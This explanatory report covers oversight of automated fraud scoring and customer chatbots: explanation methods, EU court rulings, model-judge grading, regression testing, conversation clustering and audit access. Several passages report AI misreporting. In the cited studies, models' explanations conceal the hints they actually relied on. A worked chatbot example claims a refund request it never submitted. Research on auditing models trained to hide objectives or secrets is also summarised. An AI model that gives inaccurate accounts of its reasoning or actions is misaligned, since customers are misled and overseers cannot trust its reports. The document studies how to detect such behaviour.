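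Computing the values exactly is rarely practical. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly for every model. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore approximates the values by treating the inputs as independent and the model as linear. A faster version exists for models built from decision trees.

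The software also has to decide how to represent a missing input. It usually fills the gap with values from other payments, so the result depends on which payments the analyst chose for comparison. Mixing values this way can create impossible payments, such as one from a new device with 200 earlier purchases on it. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked harmless. An auditor who doubts an operator's honesty should therefore not rely on SHAP values alone.

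All three kinds of explanation describe the model's score. If a handwritten rule blocked the payment, they don't explain the block, so the bank has to look up the rule in its log. Researchers have run experiments to test whether explanations help investigators make better decisions.

### A chatbot's account of its own reply

An operator can ask a chatbot why it gave a reply and will usually get a fluent answer. The software adds the question to the conversation, and the language model generates more text in the same way as before, so the answer is not a record of what caused the first reply. For example, an airline's chatbot might say it relied on the refund policy when the log shows that the search step never retrieved the policy.

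In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), planting hints in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. In both experiments the models wrote their reasoning before the answer, so it could have influenced the answer, unlike an account that a chatbot writes afterwards. Newer models may describe their reasoning more accurately, but the operator can't tell from the account alone.

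The operator can get better evidence by changing the prompt and running the chatbot again. Suppose the chatbot promises a refund in 90 of 100 runs with a certain passage in the prompt, and in 5 of 100 runs without it. That is strong evidence that the passage led to the promise.

### What EU courts require

The European Union has written a form of this view into law. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person has safeguards, including the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

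Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since partly answered this question in two cases about credit scores.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan because of her poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and weights as trade secrets and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision, because the lender relied so heavily on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the lender would have lacked the information to give one. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first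 interpretation of Article 22.

The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy, yet the information the firm gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The firm told her only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". A court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

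In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

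The judgment doesn't require companies to use readable models, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on an imitation of a model, because the original may have reached its scores differently.

The judges also limited what a company can withhold as a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may still never see the formula. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance.

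### When the GDPR reaches a fraud flag

Both judgments concern credit, so we must partly infer their effect on fraud detection. If software freezes a customer's account and she can't pay her rent, the decision probably meets all three conditions in Article 22. A single declined purchase may not affect her seriously enough to qualify.

A fraud flag is less likely to count as a solely automated decision if an investigator reviews it before anyone blocks the card. The SCHUFA judgment makes this less certain when a bank buys its scores from a vendor and nearly always follows them, because the customer then faces much the same gap in protection as in that case. It is also unclear how the judgment applies when a bank's staff routinely approve its own model's flags.

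Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret it, expressly says that laws may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. A bank may rely on such a law to let its software decide, but the law must provide safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include at least human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. The authorisation doesn't by itself remove the right to an explanation. Another law can restrict that right, for instance to protect other people's rights, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

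### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. The right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the decision's main elements were. A benefits agency might satisfy this by saying that a model flagged her claim and a case handler then found undeclared income. It might not have to explain why the model flagged the claim.

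Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc therefore expects it to matter mainly where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. (The Act's duties to monitor high-risk systems are separate.)

Most bank fraud models fall outside Article 86. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemption applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, even if a lender also uses the output to assess credit. The guidelines treat benefit fraud differently, because a flag can delay or stop payments that people live on. Their examples include the following systems, which also appear in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, except for the detector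 of forged documents.

| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit claims for possible fraud, after which a case handler decides | Yes |
| Detects forged documents in loan applications | No |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | No |
| Chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a benefit claim | Yes |
| Chatbot that looks up facts for a case handler, such as an applicant's age | No |
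| Assistant that helps a customer fill in a loan application | No |

*High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, points out that a system for pricing life or health insurance stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud. An airline's refund chatbot fits none of the categories on the Act's high-risk list.

It isn't entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The EU then postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. However, the postponed rules include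 those that classify systems as high-risk, so a benefits agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

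## The case for having models review chatbot replies

When a chatbot misinforms a customer about a fee, she needs the bank to notice and correct the mistake, preferably before she acts on it. An explanation is of little use to her. People who favour using language models to look for these mistakes argue mainly that an operator is responsible for every reply its chatbot gives, but its staff can read only a few.

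Suppose a bank's chatbot sends 50,000 replies a day and ten of them misstate a fee. Two employees who spend two minutes on each reply can check about 500 a day, or 1%. A random sample of that size has about a 10% chance of including any of that day's ten errors, so on average the bank would misinform about 100 customers before anyone noticed. Drawing on other studies, Commey (2026) roughly estimates in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that grading a thousand replies costs $1,000 or more with people and $10 to $50 with a language model. At those prices, grading all 50,000 replies would cost the bank at least $50,000 a day with people and $500 to $2,500 with a model.

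Providers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on how Anthropic analyses its users' conversations, reports that people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. It adds that reading them is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material.

### Two rulings on wrong answers

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets there and back,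 then applied for the reduced fare. In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss from reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered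 Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

The decision has limited authority as a precedent. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it does not bind US courts, but it is telling that the tribunal needed so little law specific to AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so it isn't clear whether a language model wrote the reply. But an operator facing the same standard of reasonable care would presumably do better if it could show that it checks replies instead of just waiting for complaints.

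A German court was more specific about checking in its ruling of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results (LG München I, 2026). Two Munich publishers had found overviews that tied them to scams and to companies they had no connection with. The first source listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. The publishers complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

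The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements because the overviews stated conclusions in their own words and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Nobody can reasonably expect a search engine to vet every page it lists, but Google could have compared its summary with the pages behind it. The judges did not accept that links to the sources excused the errors. They left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned statements.

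The law in Germany is not settled. Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal, according to *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026). *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (The Decoder, 2026) adds that in early June a Berlin court, in a different context, treated the overviews as ordinary search results. A bank whose chatbot misstates its fees would find that defence harder to use, because the bank wrote the policy that the chatbot got wrong.

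### From the log to the sample

A bank that wants models to check its chatbot has to start by logging each reply in full, along with the version of the bank's standing instructions, because small changes to those instructions can do unexpected damage. Commey tested two small open models on three tasks and found that adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut one model's passes from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from cited documents. More explicit instructions about the form of the output helped both models extract data. A bank that didn't record changes to its instructions might see replies get worse without knowing why.

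Some checks run before the customer sees the reply. Ordinary software can look for another customer's account number, a missing citation or a fee that doesn't appear in the retrieved policy. If a reply fails, the bank can have the chatbot try again or pass the conversation to an employee.

The bank should check the customer's message too. If she writes "that transfer was not mine", a polite and accurate reply about card security will not help her unless her message reaches the team that handles disputes. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a qualifying oral or written notice of an error starts a procedure that the bank must follow. Whether a chatbot message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's disclosures, so the commentary on Mondaq advises organisations to decide where such messages go before launching a chatbot.

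After the replies go out, the bank draws a sample for closer grading. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, and it includes topics nobody thought were risky. But most of it will be replies to harmless questions about opening hours, so the bank should also sample extra replies on topics where mistakes are costly, such as fees and disputes.

The bank then has to correct for the extra risky replies in the sample when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose 45,000 of the day's replies are routine and 5,000 are on risky topics, and reviewers check 250 of each. They find 2 errors among the routine replies and 20 among the risky ones. The raw error rate is 22 out of 500, or 4.4%, which is much too high because risky replies make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. Each routine reply in the sample represents 180 replies, and each risky one represents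 20. The corrected estimate is 2 × 180 + 20 × 20 = 760 errors, or about 1.5% of all replies.

### How a model judge grades a reply

A model judge is a language model that grades another system's replies against written criteria. The bank's software gives it the customer's question, the retrieved policy passages, the reply, a log of any actions the chatbot took, and the criteria. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and a short reason. The judge can be wrong, and the bank has to measure how often.

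Vague criteria are a problem for any grader. Commey suggests breaking a word like "accurate" into properties that a test can check: the documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the chatbot declines to answer when the documents don't cover the question. A person can then check the judge's decision against the same evidence.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot to refund an overdraft fee charged on Tuesday. The chatbot retrieves this policy: "We refund one overdraft fee in any 12-month period if the customer asks within 30 days of the charge. Staff must approve each refund. Approved refunds arrive within five working days." It replies: "Yes, we refund one overdraft fee a year if you ask within 60 days. I've submitted your request, and you'll have the money within five working days."

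The judge begins by splitting the reply into separate claims and comparing each one with the policy or the log.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refunds one overdraft fee a year | Policy: one fee in any 12-month period | Supported |
| Customers have 60 days to ask | Policy: 30 days | Contradicted |
| The chatbot has submitted a request | Log: no request | Contradicted |
| This customer will have the money within five working days | Policy: five working days, once staff approve | Unsupported |

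It then uses these findings to grade the reply against the rubric.

| Criterion | The reply passes if | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The policy or the log supports every claim | Fail |
| Conditions | It states every condition that could change the answer | Fail: omits staff approval |
| Actions | The log confirms every action it reports | Fail |
| Routing | Any dispute or report of fraud reaches the right team | Pass: the customer made neither |
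| Clarity | A customer could understand it without special knowledge | Pass |

The invented request is probably the worst fault, because the customer would wait for her money, assume that the bank was slow, and perhaps miss the 30-day limit. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) instructs its judge to count an action only if it appears in the log, whatever the chatbot's text implies. It also requires a reply to meet every criterion, so good marks for clarity can't make up for a false statement.

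The claim check can only compare a reply with the documents that the judge receives. If the search step fetched last year's fee schedule, a reply that repeated it would pass, so somebody still has to keep the documents current. In Moffatt's case, the reply linked to the correct policy, so a judge that compared the two should have detected the contradiction.

### Disputed grades and affected customers

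People should review the grades that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. These include passing grades on replies that customers complained about, and grades on which two judges disagree. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the replies that the judge passed. If they saw only the failures, they could correct the judge when it was too strict but would rarely find the bad replies it had passed. Commey lists a human-reviewed sample among the minimum requirements for any such system.

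Once a reviewer confirms an error, the bank can search the log for other replies on the same subject, or from the same version of the instructions, and have the judge grade those too. If the chatbot told 300 customers that they had 60 days to ask for a refund when the limit was 30, the bank can write to them before the 30 days run out, or honour the longer limit. According to the Mondaq commentary, an organisation may have to investigate a wrong answer, find out whether it affected other users and remedy the harm. Correcting the chatbot, as Air Canada proposed to do, helps only customers who ask later.

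### Replaying the same questions every day

The error rate in sampled replies depends on what customers ask, so it may rise only because they have asked harder questions. To check whether the chatbot itself has changed, an operator can keep a regression test set, a fixed list of prompts that it replays on a schedule, and compare the results with earlier runs. This can also reveal changes that the provider has not announced.

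PRISM is a system of this kind, built by employees of Yellow.ai, a company that sells chatbots to businesses. A language model reads the operator's plain-language requirements and writes test conversations, which the operator can edit. Each test contains the customer's messages, a list of pass criteria, and invented answers for any database the chatbot consults. One criterion might be that the chatbot looks up a customer's product before asking why she wants to cancel it. The software runs each conversation, and a model judge marks every criterion as pass or fail.

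If a test fails, another model call looks for the instructions responsible and rewrites only those. Chaitanya and Gundakaram first tried rewriting the instructions from scratch, but that often fixed one test and broke others. When a daily replay reveals a new failure, the operator reviews the proposed fix before using it.

PRISM ran on 35 business chatbots for 21 days, with an average of 52 tests per chatbot. Of the 735 daily replays, 728 found no failures. The other seven, on four of the chatbots, found failures in something that had previously worked, and PRISM produced a repair within 24 hours each time.

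The paper's 99% "production reliability" is the share of replays without a failure, not the share of real conversations the chatbots handled properly. The study also couldn't measure how many faults the tests missed, because it had no independent way of finding them. Some of the seven failures may not have been lasting changes, since the replays involved roughly 38,000 individual tests and a language model can answer the same prompt slightly differently even with the randomness setting at zero. An operator should rerun a failed test several times before rewriting anything. GPT-4.1 both wrote the chatbot's replies and judged them, and the results come from the vendor's own staff.

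A fixed test set also misses anything outside its list, such as a question about a product the bank launched last week or a scam that appeared yesterday. The invented database answers never fail in the unexpected ways that real databases do. Yellow.ai's operators said that the generated tests covered 91% of the scenarios they would have written, but customers can raise situations that operators would not imagine. If engineers keep changing the chatbot's instructions until every test passes, it may improve more on those tests than on anything else, so it is sensible to hold some tests back. Rewording the questions helps a little, because a different answer to a paraphrase reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right answer.

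### Grouping conversations without reading them

Operators need another way to discover questions that nobody thought to test. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, groups conversations by subject so that analysts can see what people ask about without reading the conversations.

A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then clusters the embeddings by assigning each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A model gives every cluster a title and description, and the software groups the clusters under broader headings. A bank might find a large new cluster of conversations in which customers ask why a transfer to a new payee is late, and realise that its policy documents don't explain the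 delay.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it recovered the broad categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still gives away private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the clusters that remained. The published results leave out business customers, so a bank that rents Anthropic's model would have to group its own conversations to learn about its chatbot.

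*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic's successor study to *Clio*, sorted conversations by the kind of work people were doing and tested how much analysts lose by looking only at clusters of conversations. For many questions, such as how much each group of occupations uses AI, analysing large clusters gave similar results to analysing the conversations one by one.

Other researchers doubt that Clio's privacy protection is strong enough. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a paper from Google Research, object that it depends on how well a language model obeys an instruction to omit private details, and that a future version may obey less well. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's summaries. Urania instead offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what the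 system publishes. If *x* and *x′* are two collections that differ by a single conversation, and *M* is the system, then for any set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. A customer who has had ten conversations gets weaker protection, because the limit applies to each conversation separately.

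Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. For each conversation in a sample from each large enough cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a prepared list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords, and a model writes the published summary from those alone. The bank in the earlier example might learn that many customers discussed overdrafts, refunds and deadlines, but not that the chatbot had been telling them 60 days.

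Clio's privacy safeguards also limit the detail it can show. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards can hide important clusters and that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case. If the operator discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, an error that misled 30 customers may never appear. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. A bank that wants to write to the customers it has misinformed also needs to identify them, so it could reasonably let most staff see clusters and a few see conversations.

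### Delays, blocked answers and stored conversations

Checking replies before they are sent makes customers wait longer. A model judge needs the whole reply before it can grade it, so the customer has to wait for two models, and the bank can't display the text as the chatbot writes it. The judge will also block some good answers. Tamkin and colleagues found, for instance, that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

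The number of blocked replies depends heavily on which ones the bank checks. In the earlier example, about 760 of the day's 50,000 replies contain errors. If a judge stops 80% of bad replies and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones, checking everything would stop about 608 bad replies and block 985 good ones. Checking only the 5,000 risky replies, about 400 of which are wrong, would stop about 320 bad replies and block 92 good ones. It makes sense to hold the risky replies for checking and grade the rest after they are sent. A blocked reply can go to an employee, so the customer may still get an answer, though more slowly.

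If replies are graded after they are sent, some customers will act on a wrong one before the bank can correct it. Moffatt booked the first flight on the day the chatbot answered, so an overnight check would have come too late for that booking. Air Canada would still have had about four days to send Moffatt a correction before the return flight was booked.

Stored conversations are a privacy risk even when the grading is good. Customers tell a bank's chatbot about debts, illnesses and divorces, and a thief who broke into the log could read all of it. If another company runs the judge, that company may hold a copy too. The bank can reduce the risk by removing details the judge doesn't need, keeping customers' names in a separate system and limiting who can match names to conversations. Once the time for correcting mistakes has passed, it can also delete the full text and keep only the grades,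 unless the law requires it to keep the record.

If the operator deletes the text, a customer who complains later may be unable to prove what the chatbot told her. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but a customer without one would need the operator's log.

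## The case for independent examination

An operator holds nearly all the evidence about its own system. It keeps the logs, writes the criteria for its model judge, sets the alarm thresholds and decides whether outsiders see the results. People who favour independent examination argue that even an honest operator shouldn't be the only one to check this evidence.

An operator can accurately measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of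 the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the problem. A bank could make a similar mistake by judging its fraud model only on the losses it has to cover. If a false alarm freezes a customer's account and she misses her rent, her loss won't appear in the bank's figures.

Operators also have reasons to avoid testing their own systems thoroughly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a deeper audit can expose weak performance or poor risk management, which may hurt a company's reputation and make it legally liable. A thorough internal test carries the same risk. A bank that discovers its chatbot has been misquoting a fee may have to repay customers, and it now has a record of the error that a claimant's lawyer can request.

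An operator that does examine its system can still choose which results to show. Suppose a vendor compares a new model with the old one on 20 independent measures, and the two are equally good. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The vendor can then publish only the measures that showed an improvement.

An outside examiner can do better only if she has legal backing and access to the evidence. Otherwise the operator can turn her away, hire a more agreeable auditor next year, or ignore her report. The independent critics that banks are supposed to use under SR 26-2 may be the bank's own employees, so they don't fully solve this problem.

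### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues use the term "black-box access" when an auditor can only send a system inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, and grey-box access lets them examine some of those internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, training data, source code and internal test results. Casper and colleagues have no separate level for decision logs, but logs matter a great deal for a bank or benefits agency because they record what happened to real people.

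| Access | What an examiner can establish | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing an input changes the output; that particular faults exist | Rare faults; how the system treated real customers |
| Decision logs | Flag rates and known errors among real cases, by group and over time | Why the model erred; errors that nobody discovered |
| Documentation and training data | Whether the developers chose a sensible goal, suitable data and fair tests | Whether the finished model behaves as the documents describe |
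| Model internals | How the model computes its outputs; some hidden behaviour | Whether the goal was right; harm that arises outside the model |

Queries let an examiner run controlled experiments. Suppose she sends a fraud model 2,000 pairs of invented payments, identical except that one customer's postcode is in area A and the other's is in area B. Even one pair with different outcomes would normally prove that the postcode matters. To find out whether the model treats one area worse, she counts how often it flags only the payment from each area. If it flags only the area A payment in 60 pairs and only the area B payment in 20, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

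An examiner who tests a random sample of outputs can't prove that a fault is absent. If a chatbot answers 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions without a mistake, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 0.1%. A bank that sends 50,000 replies a day could still be sending up to 50 wrong ones. The estimate also doesn't cover questions designed to make the chatbot fail.

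Deliberate concealment is even harder to detect. Suppose an employee has altered a fraud model so that it never flags payments to one merchant out of 200,000. An examiner who tests 10,000 payments to randomly chosen merchants has only about a 5% chance of testing a payment to that merchant, and she probably wouldn't find one unflagged payment suspicious. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests in advance can change a system's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

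Examiners can use logs to answer a different set of questions. Researchers found the flaw in the healthcare algorithm because they had its scores for real patients and those patients' health records. With a bank's full log, an examiner can compare flag rates between regions, rerun a disputed decision, and check whether the bank used the threshold it claims to use. She should be careful about the error rates she calculates, because the labels may be late, missing or wrong.

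Documentation and training data help an auditor find the source of a fault. They might show that engineers trained a fraud model on data from customers in one country before the bank used it in another. Casper and colleagues add that internal test reports show how a developer responded to problems it found, and that access to working code can save auditors weeks of rebuilding it.

With access to a neural network's internals, an auditor can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. Software can use them to search much more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that make the system fail. The auditor can also test what information the model holds. In an example from Casper and colleagues, she worries that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries could only turn up examples of this behavior. If she found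 that nobody could tell a user's politics from the model's internal values, she would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. Many fraud models consist of decision trees instead, and an auditor could search their branches directly for a suspicious merchant number.

### How strong the case for deeper access is

Casper and colleagues surveyed technical research. They didn't run the same audit with different levels of access and compare the results. Much of the research they cite concerns neural networks that process images or language, and it may apply less well to a bank's decision trees. Some of the authors work for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

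Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), takes a position in between. It argues that auditors should get at least query access, because this balances the usefulness of an audit against trade secrets, privacy and efficiency, and proposes a framework for deciding when they need more. It also recommends statistical tests, like the one with postcodes, which people can interpret even when the model is complex.

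Two experiments with language models are relevant to the dispute. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the hidden-objective exercise that NIST's report cites. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This supports deeper access, but because the training data mattered so much, it is better evidence for access to the data than for access to the model's internals. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues got a different result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), after training models to conceal facts. In most of their tests, the best way to extract a secret was a query in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, which some commercial services don't allow.

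The right level of access therefore depends on the question. An examiner could use queries and logs to answer most of a customer's questions, such as how often honest people lose their cards and whether people in the customer's area lose them more often. Access to the system's internals matters more when the examiner suspects that someone has hidden something, or when a rare failure would do great harm. Casper and colleagues want examiners to disclose what access they had, because a weak audit can lead the public to trust a system without good reason.

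### What auditors named as obstacles

Access doesn't help an auditor who can't use it. In *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025) interviewed four people from two of the world's four largest accounting firms. One had left auditing for a PhD. The semi-structured interviews covered the same five themes but left room for follow-up questions. They focused on fraud that people commit or conceal with AI systems, rather than on the fraud-detection models that banks use.

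The interviewees said that many financial auditors don't understand AI systems well enough to assess them, and that auditors' cooperation with IT specialists is limited and often ineffective. They also described trouble getting access. A senior director said that without proper access and cooperation from the organisation, "the audit can't continue". Another interviewee complained that auditors can't look at every transaction, so they may miss fraud outside their sample. This last problem should be easier to solve for automated decisions, because an auditor with a complete log can use software to check every case.

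The four disagreed about whether opacity was a new kind of risk. Two thought it was just another of the opportunities for fraud that auditors already look for. The senior director suggested replacing the vague idea of opacity with questions an auditor can answer: who controls the model, whether anyone has documented its logic, and whether anyone can verify the outcomes.

Four interviews can't show how common these obstacles are, and Zweers and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The interviewees were also responding to the researchers' own theory that opacity helps cause fraud. The paper takes its account of access levels largely from Casper and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence for their conclusions.

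### The EU's logging and monitoring duties

The EU's AI Act requires the organisations behind high-risk systems to create much of the evidence an examiner would need. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article lists what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Another system's log might therefore comply and still lack the feature values an examiner needs to rerun a decision.

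Article 26 applies to operators ("deployers" in the Act). They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Six months could be too short for someone who learns a year later that a benefits agency is demanding repayment, although the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose.

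Article 72 requires a provider that has sold a system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as it is in use, including data from operators where relevant. This could help with a problem raised at the NIST workshops, that developers don't know how people use their models.

These three articles leave the checking to the companies and agencies. Even before a benefits system goes on sale, the provider normally assesses its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later. The Act gives them access to the documentation and the data used for training and testing, but they can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

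These duties depend on the same high-risk list as Article 86, so they generally apply to a model that flags benefit claims for fraud, but not to a bank's fraud model or customer-service chatbot. For the chatbot, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are talking to a machine.

The postponement moves Articles 12 and 26 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It doesn't mention Article 72, but that article has no listed systems to cover until the classification rules apply. Ragnedda and Ruiu see the delay as a chance to improve the assessments, for example by making it compulsory to consult the people a public system affects.

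### Illinois requires audits, and California regulates auditors

Illinois has gone further than the EU by requiring annual outside audits under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

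The duty applies to very few companies. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed Act, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this computing threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

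A bank doesn't become a frontier developer by renting one of these models for its chatbot, and it can't rely on the developer's audit to check the chatbot's answers. The audit covers whether the developer has followed the law's requirements for managing and reporting catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could pass the audit even if its model tells the bank's customers that they have 60 days to claim a refund when they have 30.

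The bill's terms for auditors are still a useful model for other systems. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so she may still feel some pressure to please the developer. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and her report must describe her methods and any material failures to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

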